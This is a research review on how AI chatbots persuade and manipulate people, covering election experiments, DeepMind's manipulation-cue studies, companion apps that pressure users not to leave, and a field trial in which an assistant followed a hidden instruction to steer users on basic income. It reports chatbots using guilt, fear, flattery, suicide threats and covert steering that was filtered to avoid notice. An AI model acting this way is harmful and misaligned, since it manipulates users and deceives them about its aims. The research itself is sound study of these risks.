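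A toy calculation shows how much the second explanation could matter. Suppose a voter's opinion is the average of everything she has heard, with each item scored from 0 to 100. If she has heard 100 things about a candidate, averaging 20, and a chatbot adds five favourable facts worth 80 each, her opinion rises to about 23. If she has heard only three things about a ballot measure, also averaging 20, five facts worth 80 each raise her opinion to 57.5. People don't average like this, but the example shows how a conversation that barely changes a voter's opinion of a famous candidate can greatly change her opinion of an obscure proposal.

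Ballot measures carry no party label, and ordinary campaigning moves votes on them. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* reports that ads have larger, though still small, effects in contests below the top of the ticket, such as House races. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

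The results from Canada and Poland fit less well with the work of Kalla and Broockman, who would expect voters to be hardest to move in the final weeks before an election. The chatbots moved voters about 10 points in those weeks, much more than they had moved Americans two months before an election. One reason may be that surveys record reactions within minutes, before the news and voters' friends can undo them. Party loyalty might also be weaker where there are more parties, but these experiments didn't test that.

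### From points to votes

As the tram example showed, points on a preference scale are not votes, and a 3.9-point shift can mean very different numbers of changed votes. Take 1,000 likely Trump voters on a scale where 0 means certain to choose Trump, 100 means certain to choose Harris, and 50 is the dividing line. If they all move up 3.9 points, someone who started at 10 ends at 13.9 and still votes for Trump. Only those who started between 46.1 and 50 cross the line, and there might be 20 of them or none. The average shift would also be 3.9 points if 39 people went from 0 to 100 and nobody else moved, which would change 39 votes.

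Lin and colleagues asked people about the vote itself. Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that among Americans who had not planned to vote for the chatbot's candidate, one in 21 switched to Harris after talking with the pro-Harris chatbot and one in 35 switched to Trump after talking with the pro-Trump one. In Canada and Poland, about one in ten people changed their stated vote, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

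These are statements of intention, and nobody checked how the participants actually voted. The press reports also include no figures for a control group.

The percentage-point figures for policies also need care, because Chen, Kalla and Le counted people with no opinion as not supporting the policy. Someone who moved from indifferent to mildly in favour therefore counts as a full convert, even though that person might not bother to vote on it.

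A real switch counts double, however, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. If the Harris campaign had got 21,000 likely Trump voters to talk to its chatbot and one in 21 had really switched, the gap between the candidates would have moved by 2,000 votes. That could decide a very close state, but the campaign would first have to get that many of its opponent's supporters to talk to a chatbot they knew was meant to change their minds.

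### Petitions and donations

Campaigns also want people to take actions such as signing petitions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments in Britain with 14,779 people, using real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. A chatbot spent about seven minutes trying to get each participant to sign, without disclosing this aim. Signing meant opening the petition's page, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates. The control group instead talked about a neutral topic such as recycling.

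The chatbot raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first also gave about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. They clicked slightly more often in a tedious task that earned it money, but that result depended on a single petition about child poverty. The chatbot's effects matched or exceeded many that the researchers found in other petition-signing experiments, which used face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, although those studies varied widely.

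The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. The effect on signatures was 21.2 points for helping people plan when and how they would act, and 23.7 points for letting the model combine all the strategies.

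These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight also produced similar numbers of signatures, so there was little variation to predict. And the analysis compares versions of the chatbot rather than individual people, so it doesn't show whether people who changed their minds were more likely to sign.

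Part of the explanation is that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. A supporter of electoral reform needs a reason to sign now rather than more facts about it. So the best audience for a campaign's chatbot is opponents if the campaign wants to change opinions, and supporters if it wants action.

Neither experiment measured turnout, so it is unknown whether this effect extends to voting. People could sign the petition with one click when the conversation ended, whereas a voter has to remember to vote days later and perhaps queue. Ordinary campaigns are better at getting supporters to vote than at winning over opponents, which at least suggests that raising turnout is a promising use for chatbots.

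### How long the effects last

About a third of the effect on American voters remained after a month. For likely Trump voters, that would leave about 1.3 of the original 3.9 points, roughly a television ad's same-day effect on a candidate's favourability. Changes in policy opinions may last somewhat longer. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had people discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and 60 percent of the effect remained three weeks later. The follow-up to the contest with the debaters showed that most of the effect disappears over five to ten months.

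The effect of a conversation in spring will have mostly worn off by a November election, but in the final weeks voters have heard the other side and, if Kalla and Broockman are right, hardly move at all. In the experiments they reviewed, early contact shifted voters by about 2 points when researchers asked immediately, but had no detectable effect closer to the election. Campaigns avoid this timing problem when they seek actions such as signing a petition or donating, because the organisation keeps the email address or the money even if the person's enthusiasm fades.

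### When both sides have a chatbot

Suppose the Trump campaign had responded with its own chatbot and persuaded 21,000 likely Harris voters to talk to it. If one in 35 had switched to Trump, he would have gained 600 votes and lost 1,000, changing the gap by 800 votes instead of 2,000.

No published experiment seems to have tested what happens when both chatbots talk to the same voter. Kalla and Broockman cite research in which hearing both sides weakened, and often eliminated, the effect of each side's framing. But a chatbot can supply new facts as well as frame the question. A voter who hears both cases on the tram line might keep her original view but be better informed, or she might side with whichever chatbot had the better case.

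The same technology can help one side more than the other. In the American election the pro-Harris chatbot did better than the pro-Trump one, and all four models that Chen, Kalla and Le tested in November moved people further towards the liberal position than away from it. Chatbots may argue better for the left, or the conservatives who take online surveys may be easier to persuade. But when Velez and colleagues had a chatbot argue openly about universal basic income, it moved supporters against the idea almost twice as far as it moved opponents towards it.

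A campaign can also attack its rival's chatbot instead of answering its arguments. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested the effect of leading people to see a chatbot as politically biased. People given the stronger version of this treatment rated the chatbot 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. They also became less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again and trusted chatbots in general slightly less, so a campaign that attacked its rival's chatbot might also damage its own.

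## When a chatbot manipulates instead of arguing

Most experiments so far have measured changes in people's opinions or choices, but such changes alone can't show that a chatbot manipulated anyone. Some researchers have looked for manipulation in the conversations themselves.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the attempt to get around a person's reasoning, which they count as a harm even if it fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person.

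Suppose a chatbot tries to shame a shopper into buying a $300 vacuum cleaner. If she laughs and closes the window, she has suffered only process harm. If she buys it and then can't pay her rent, she has suffered both process harm and outcome harm. If the chatbot instead gives her sound reasons honestly, and she buys the vacuum but regrets it a month later, the outcome is bad but she wasn't manipulated.

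A developer can check a model's replies for manipulation before releasing the model, but measuring whether those replies change people's minds requires many participants. If manipulative replies reliably changed people's minds, developers could test a model's safety by counting such replies instead of running a large study.

### Nine studies with three conditions

The DeepMind researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The chatbot was Gemini 3 Pro. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions:

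- **Told to manipulate.** The system prompt gave the model a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use specific manipulative cues.
- **Covert goal only.** The model had a covert goal but no instruction to use the cues. The prompt told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- **Cards.** Participants read one-sided information cards and had no chatbot.

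The researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency.

A participant who began on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards counted as moved after crossing the midpoint of the 100-point belief scale. Someone who began neutral or already on the same side had to move at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

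Participants then had a chance to act. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus worth $3 in the United States. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, could ask to see a financial adviser, and could stake a further $1 on their chosen strategy. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that left people groggy and a slow-acting one that didn't. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

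The percentages below come from the researchers' counts for all three countries together.

| Domain and result | Told to manipulate | Covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: switched funds | 65% | 62% | 35% |
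| Finance: strengthened preference | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: switched supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened preference | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The chatbot beat the cards by the widest margin in finance, partly because the finance cards worked so badly. Only 17 percent of people who read them strengthened their preference, compared with 47 percent for the policy cards and 58 percent for the health cards. The finance chatbot strengthened fewer people's views than the policy chatbot did.

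On health topics, the chatbot with only a covert goal did no better than the cards at switching people's preferences, and it did worse at strengthening them. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that built-in safeguards on medical topics may have made it stick closely to its instructions. The cards may also have had an advantage because they were presented as reviews by people who had tried the supplements.

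Participants' actions changed less than their beliefs. The chatbot reliably made them more likely to sign a petition and stake their bonus, but not to donate, request an adviser or pay for supplements. The bonus result is ambiguous, because participants bet on their own final strategy and may simply have felt more confident after a conversation.

Indian participants differed from British and American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in only 5 of 12. Indian participants were less likely than the others to strengthen their views on policy and health, but more likely to sign, ask for advice or pay. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their policy views and to donate. Because these comparisons pool the chatbot and card groups, they show that responses to the whole procedure vary by country, but not that the chatbot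 manipulates Indians more easily than Britons.

The researchers randomly chose which option to promote and kept the stakes small for ethical reasons, so none of this shows that anyone was harmed.

### More manipulation did not reliably mean more success

A language model searched the policy conversations for the eight cues. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when the chatbot had only a covert goal. Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common cues. The 8.8 percent figure shows that a model may use some manipulative cues without being asked, simply because it has a goal to reach.

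The chatbot told to manipulate used cues in more than three times as many of its replies, but it had no reliable advantage on any of the four policy measures. Its lead in switching people was about 3 points, which could be due to chance, though a true advantage of several points is still possible.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 233 people made financial and emotional decisions. A chatbot with a hidden objective swayed their choices about as well as one that also used established psychological tactics.

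In the health studies, however, the share of people who switched rose from 41 to 55 percent when the chatbot was instructed to manipulate, a statistically reliable difference. Nobody knows whether cues produced this gain, because the researchers counted them only in the policy conversations, where they had checked that the counting worked. Participants also rated the manipulative health chatbot as more knowledgeable than the other one, which could explain part of the gain.

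Results also varied by cue. People were less likely to change their beliefs in policy conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so in conversations with maligning or doubt about their surroundings. No cue was significantly associated with signing or donating. These are correlations, and a chatbot might appeal to fear when someone is already resisting.

Counting manipulative cues therefore can't replace measuring outcomes when testing models. A model could pass a test for guilt trips and false urgency and still be very good at moving people towards a hidden goal. But a test that measured only whether people changed their minds would penalise a model for arguing well. Because results differ between domains, a good result on politics is also weak evidence of how the same model would behave when advising someone about their savings.

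Using simulated participants instead of people would save money, but it raises the measured rates of cues. When another language model played the participant, cues appeared in 64.5 percent of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and in 22.3 percent from the one with only a covert goal. Both rates were more than twice as high as with real people, though the chatbot told to manipulate had the higher rate in either case.

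Google DeepMind has used these evaluations to test Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026). King cautions that behaviour in the lab does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company plans to study images, audio and video next, as well as models that can take actions.

The policy results suggest that sponsors have little reason to use crude manipulation. A campaign that told its chatbot to frighten people would risk a scandal and gain little or nothing over one that only gave its chatbot a goal.

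### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. Here the provider is acting for itself rather than for an outside advertiser or campaign. It wants users to spend more time in the app because longer use brings in more money from subscriptions, purchases and ads. Emotional pressure is better suited to keeping users in the app than to winning an argument about policy.

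*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps, exchange four messages with the companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of them classed 59 percent of the replies as manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai, 13.5 percent on Chai and none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

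Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave. The rates for the other five apps don't closely match how the apps make money. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, but one of them had the highest rate of the five and another had the lowest. Some of the pressure may come from the dramatic characters that users create on these platforms rather than from a company's decision to keep people talking.

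To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or keep chatting. In a separate study, 1,137 people read an imaginary exchange containing one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
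|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. The paper's headline figure is an increase of up to 14 times in engagement after the goodbye, but the multiple is so large because people in the control group wrote almost nothing. The best tactic added less than a minute and a half. The participants had also been told to say goodbye, so they may have had no other reason to leave.

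People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Hints that the chatbot had more to say made them curious, and the other tactics worked partly by making them angry, so they wrote back to object. Many replied out of politeness. In a sample of people who kept writing, 75 percent repeated that they wanted to leave.

The hint was the most effective tactic and also the safest for the company, since people who read it were no more inclined to quit than those who read a neutral farewell. Clinging and grabbing put people off, so competition might drive out these uglier tactics and leave the most effective one in place.

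These were first meetings, and pressure may work differently on someone who has grown attached to the AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that companies whose apps earn money from engagement have a reason to make the AI seem distressed, because this triggers the user's urge to look after it. It predicts that these appeals will hold people longer the more attached they are. De Freitas and colleagues found no difference between 5 and 15 minutes of acquaintance, but they tested only the curiosity tactic, and ten more minutes is little time to form an attachment.

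Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman's companion asked her repeatedly every morning whether she really loved him. When another participant complained that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. When one woman tried to break up with her companion, it threatened to kill itself. A user had based that character on a mentally ill figure from a novel, so the threat isn't good evidence of what the company intended. The study also can't show how common such behavior is, because it covered only 16 volunteers.

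Companion apps also pressure users outside the conversation. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) followed a script through five of the most popular companion apps, from signing up to cancelling a subscription. All five had design tricks that increase spending or use. One app, HiWaifu, played a full-screen video ad every time the user opened a chat, so advertisers also benefited from each return to the companion. None of these studies tested a companion that pressed its user to buy another company's product or vote for a candidate.

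### Hard cases

A threat of suicide is easy to classify, but people disagree about how to classify the subtler methods available to sponsors. The language model that counted cues for the DeepMind study was about 95 percent accurate on clear examples and 57 percent accurate on deliberately difficult ones. Experts' labels for a small sample of the difficult replies agreed only weakly with the model's labels, and agreed with ordinary people's labels no better than chance.

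A chatbot might give a voter 25 true facts in favour of the tram and leave out a report of rising costs. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, argues that hiding facts the listener would find relevant is manipulation, even when the speaker honestly believes in the cause. The voter may reason well, but only from the facts someone else has selected. Breakey excuses speakers who run out of time to present the other side, though only up to a point when the discussion is long. That excuse barely applies to a chatbot that can write 300 words in a second.

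The best defence of a chatbot that presents facts selectively is that all advocacy is selective. Nobody expects a politician or a salesperson to present the opposing case, and Breakey agrees that omission isn't manipulation when the listener has a compelling reason to expect it. Somebody also has to decide which facts come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of a man on a crowded train, who can't avoid bumping into people but isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

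Breakey's condition seems the right way to separate argument from manipulation. A chatbot labelled as a campaign's may argue one side, but a general assistant that does so on secret instructions is manipulating its user. By the same standard, the cards in the DeepMind policy studies were manipulative too, because they gave only one side but were made to look like summaries of search results.

A confident false claim is deceptive only if it is deliberate. A model that gives a wrong passenger figure for the tram may have no intention of misleading anyone, and its sponsor may have asked only for plenty of facts. One influential account defines manipulation as an attempt to make people violate what the manipulator regards as norms of belief, desire or emotion. By that definition, an honest mistake would not be manipulation. *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that this account fails.

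A false figure does a voter the same harm whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Rauh and colleagues use a definition of manipulative design that requires only a benefit to the designer at the user's expense, not intent. Intent may also be easier to find in the sponsor than in the model. Prompts that ask for many facts can make a chatbot less accurate, and a sponsor who knows this and keeps the prompt has accepted falsehoods in order to persuade. By any reasonable standard, that sponsor is manipulating voters, though a single unnoticed error would not count as manipulation.

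Flattery is harder to condemn. People charm each other all the time, compliments can be true, and some users pay for a companion because it is kind to them. De Freitas and colleagues treat enjoyment as a sign that an app is providing value instead of manipulating people, and flattery would easily pass that test.

But flattery works by being enjoyable, so the test may be a poor one. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating was "actually a very smart thing to do", and she came to trust its judgement more and ask for it more often. The praise was no evidence that its judgement was good. Flattery seems harmless when it only makes a conversation pleasant, but it becomes manipulation when a sponsor uses it to win undeserved trust for a recommendation.

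Everything a chatbot says about a product can be true even if it doesn't disclose that the recommendation was paid for. A defender of this practice could say that the $300 vacuum cleaner may be the best choice, that shop assistants rarely mention their commissions, and that adults know companies want to make money. In the Princeton book experiment, most people who had kept their book still kept it after learning about the sponsorship, so the secrecy apparently made little difference to them.

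Breakey proposes a "sunlight test", which a method of influence fails if it works only while the other person doesn't understand it. A chatbot's paid recommendation fails if the shopper would have compared prices or asked someone else had she known about the payment. A shopper also has less reason to question advice when she doesn't know the motive behind it, an argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects with Radim Belohrad.

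This is the stronger argument when the chatbot presents itself as impartial. The readers in the book experiment learned about the sponsorship only after choosing a book, so they had no reason to ask beforehand why the chatbot was so unenthusiastic about the other four.

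## How much persuasion reaches people in ordinary use

In nearly all the political experiments so far, researchers paid people to talk with a chatbot about a set subject. Outside an experiment, a chatbot can persuade someone only if the person opens it, the subject comes up, and the conversation lasts long enough to have an effect. Velez and colleagues left most of this to chance in their study, described earlier, which found a tenfold gap between stealth and overt persuasion.

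### An assistant with a hidden goal

The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 4,423 enrolled. People who already used a chatbot could have it write a summary of their preferences for the new assistant to use from the start. For four weeks participants got used to the new assistant by planning trips, checking political claims and doing other paid tasks. Their trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

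In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

- **Stealth (1,422 people).** For eight weeks, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's existing view of universal basic income.
- **Control (1,106 people).** The assistant had no such instruction.
- **One overt conversation (632 people).** The assistant had no such instruction either, but these people had the overt conversation in the closing survey.

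Under the stealth instruction, when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation, the assistant was to explain basic income and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation and only where it fitted. Someone who asked for help with a budget after losing a job might get the budget, followed by a remark that regular payments to everyone would make periods without work easier to survive. If a second model judged that the closing paragraph looked forced, the software deleted it before the participant saw it.

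The resulting shift of 0.034 SD amounts to 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with half a point (0.36 SD) for the overt conversation. The plausible range for the stealth effect is about zero to 0.07 SD, so the effect is probably real, but the evidence is barely enough to say so. Weekly surveys along the way detected no effect and no sign that one was building up.

### Why eight weeks did less than one conversation

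This is partly because many people never encountered the argument. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added suggestions for conversations about money and put an economics story in the assistant's daily news digest. These additions were identical for all three groups. By the end, 40 percent of the stealth group had still never seen the assistant mention basic income.

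This subject was chosen because it comes up easily. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5 percent of conversations on the platform, and economic problems 1.8 percent. Immigration accounted for 0.3 percent and abortion for 0.04 percent, so a sponsor who wanted to slip in remarks about abortion would have had very few opportunities.

But low exposure can't explain most of the gap. With the hidden instruction, the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side rose by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than 60 partly because some mentions of basic income didn't argue that side.) If the instruction affected only the people who heard the argument, the average effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 SD, which is only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. Limited exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and the smaller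 effect on those exposed accounts for a factor of about five.

One likely cause of that weakness is brevity. The sentences that mentioned basic income totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the overt one. Chatbots seem to persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information, and a passing remark can't hold much. People whose earlier conversations suggested many openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those with few openings, but their views moved no further.

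Timing may matter too. The researchers measured the overt conversation's effect immediately, while a stealth remark could have come weeks before the closing survey. Among people whose conversations had given the assistant a chance to make the argument in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those who heard it was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. Over the previous seven days, it was about 0.09 SD. The effect seems to fade quickly, but people chose when to talk about money, so the comparison isn't randomised.

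In a separate test, single conversations with the same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, shifted views on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations respectively, so the earlier result was not due to the models being unable to persuade.

The social media pilot discussed earlier falls between the two extremes. The assistant had a hidden instruction to defend social media, but the researchers paid participants to raise the subject themselves. Compared with an instruction to give a balanced account, the hidden instruction moved views by 0.17 SD, more than twice the effect on people who heard the stealth argument about basic income. The ratio is rough because the two results concern different subjects and use different comparisons. Still, hidden steering seems to work better when the user has already asked about the topic, as a voter looking for advice would have.

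### What the participants noticed

Even with this restrained instruction, the stealth group rated the assistant 0.13 SD higher than the control group did on trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD higher on seeming biased. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a provider that tried this could lose customers.

That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Trust in the assistant did not fall detectably, and the stealth group sent about as many messages as the others. But they were paid $4 a week, which gave them a reason to stay even if they were annoyed.

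A provider could argue harder, but then people would notice. People who had the overt conversation rated their chatbot 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them than people who had chatted about autumn did. The overt conversation changed views about ten times as much as the stealth instruction did, and raised ratings of attempted persuasion about twelve times as much. The overt ratings cover one conversation and the stealth ratings cover weeks of use, but the comparison provides no evidence that hiding the argument reduced suspicion without a similar loss of persuasion.

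To test how the two styles might appeal to users, the researchers also had a model reply to 437 opening messages from participants under the overt instruction. Another model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored these replies lower than the stealth ones. People who ask for a recipe or a budget presumably don't want an argument about welfare policy.

### How far the result carries over

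Several features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, so people could change position without going against their party. The payments kept participants talking, and the added news stories and suggestions steered them towards economics. The same method would probably be less persuasive on immigration or in a presidential race.

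Other features of the experiment also limited the persuasion. The instruction allowed only a remark or two, and the researchers did not use post-training to make the models more persuasive, nor did they give them slanted sources. Participants had used the assistant for only a month, and the consent form had told them they might encounter persuasive material. The experiment also covered only one issue, while a provider could slant many answers in the same political direction. That would give the provider more chances to persuade people, but it would also make outsiders more likely to notice the slant.

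The most important of these limits seems to be how restrained the instruction was. The results suggest that a provider would gain very little from dropping remarks into conversations about other things. They don't show how much it would gain from slanting a long answer to someone who has asked which candidate for judge is better.

### What it costs to get a conversation

A campaign that can't change a popular chatbot's instructions has to persuade people to talk to its own chatbot. Chen and colleagues tried this to find out how much it costs. Their framework, which supplied two of the four conditions at the start, measures what a sponsor pays for each person who both receives a message and accepts it.

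Researchers measured acceptance with a survey experiment on lower college fees for immigrants without legal status. Both a video and a chatbot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had an effect of about 5 percentage points around a month later. To find out what reaching people costs, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, then others offering $1 for a conversation. They also calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a website for paid surveys.

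The unpaid invitations cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, or $3.63 per conversation. Running the model added about 5 cents to each. If one conversation in 20 wins a supporter, each supporter costs $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
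| Chatbot, invitation on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, invitation with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, survey website | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper, but this depends heavily on the third column. People in a survey watch a video because they are told to, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of its effect would survive on YouTube. The median answer was 14 percent, with a range of 1 to 60 percent. The researchers used the lowest, 1 percent, because field experiments tend to find very small effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. They did not discount the chatbot's effect at all.

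With the median answer, the video would have an effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter, a tenth of the price of the unpaid chatbot invitation. Even at 2 percent, the video would cost $50, which removes almost all of the chatbot's advantage. The real discount could be close to 1 percent, but the chatbot's lower price is not an established finding, because such a small change in one guess reverses it.

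The estimate of the chatbot's effect is probably also too high, because Chen and colleagues found from the transcripts that people recruited through Meta were less engaged than survey participants. The 102 people counted as starting a conversation for $1 included anyone who typed a single message. Only 73 wrote at least twice, and counting only those would raise the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to over $70.

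Newer models, however, may lower the cost. In the later experiment on the same policy, chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive as a video, measured immediately. If that advantage lasted a month, the cost range of $48 to $74 would fall to roughly $32 to $49. These figures are for gaining support for a little-known policy, and switching a vote between two famous candidates would cost far more.

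Apart from price, a chatbot campaign is limited by how many people it can get to take part. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for an estimated 5,500 persuaded voters if all of them took part. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the paid invitation, and fewer than one in 100 of them had a conversation with at least two replies. The researchers estimate that showing the invitation to 130 million adults would yield about 57,000 persuaded voters. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and yield about 21,000.

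Those last two figures work out to similar rates, 0.044 and 0.05 persuaded voters per 100 people who saw an ad. Almost everyone declines the invitation to talk to the chatbot, but it is effective with the few who stay. The video reaches everyone but is assumed to have very little effect on them.

### Reach and effect in an imaginary election

Suppose a state is about to vote on a basic income, and a million voters lean against it. The state and voter numbers are invented, but the effects come from the field experiment and the response rate comes from the Meta test.

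| Route | Voters covered | Effect on support | Extra supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign advertises its own chatbot to all of them | 9,000 | 21 points | about 1,900 |
| Provider steers an assistant that half of them use | 500,000 | 1 point | 5,000 |
| Every voter has an overt conversation | 1,000,000 | 21 points | 210,000 |

The alarming headline figures correspond to the scenario in the last row, which no campaign could achieve. Of the two more realistic routes, the one with much weaker persuasion wins more supporters because the provider doesn't have to recruit anyone. The 1-point effect already accounts for the people who never hear the argument.

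The 5,000 figure is extremely uncertain, because the experiment's plausible range of −1.6 to 3.7 points means the result could be anything from a loss of 8,000 supporters to a gain of 18,500. The other rows are probably too high, since the 21-point effect was measured within minutes and would shrink before polling day. Still, the comparison shows that the company that already has the audience, or a sponsor able to buy that company's cooperation, is best placed to use chatbots for political influence.

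Advertisers face less of this problem. A shopper who asks which vacuum cleaner to buy has raised the sponsor's subject herself.

### How often people ask about politics

Some voters ask chatbots for help with their ballots. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He had it list the contests, explained his political beliefs, and asked how the Senate candidates differed on issues such as immigration. ChatGPT told him that it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, but could compare candidates by criteria he chose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Mia Taylor, who photographed her Los Angeles County ballot, which listed dozens of local contests, and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude at first declined to answer.

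Stories like these show that persuasion happens but not how often. The best figures come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in late September. About 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were specifically about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01 percent, or one in 10,000.

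Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* had reported just over 1 percent in the weeks before the 2024 presidential election, but that figure isn't directly comparable because it also covered businesses using the model through their own software.

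Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used a narrower definition of politics and found that about half a percent of conversations in April and May 2026 were political, about the same share as for home furnishing. Nearly half of these political conversations produced an explanation, and only 3 percent ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states that held primary elections in May, the political share rose by about 20 percent compared with 22 states that voted later. Conversations about personal finance and world affairs showed no such rise, so the primaries probably caused it.

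These figures are all shares of conversations, and a small share of conversations can involve a large share of people. In the field experiment, the assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of the stealth group's conversations, but over eight weeks those conversations reached 60 percent of the group. On the same platform, 0.74 percent of conversations concerned the midterms. Participants averaged about 64 conversations each, so there was roughly one midterm conversation for every two people. A few enthusiasts probably had several and most people had none. Participants were also paid to chat, so ordinary users may chat less.

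The people who bring up politics with chatbots may also be hard to influence. Velez and colleagues expect them to be the most politically engaged, and such people tend to have firm opinions. That is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot could change many votes for the Senate, but a weaker one in races lower on the ballot, where even engaged voters may never have heard of the candidates. Voters told NPR that they used chatbots for contests with little news coverage, and Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Persuasion of any kind also tends to work best in those contests.

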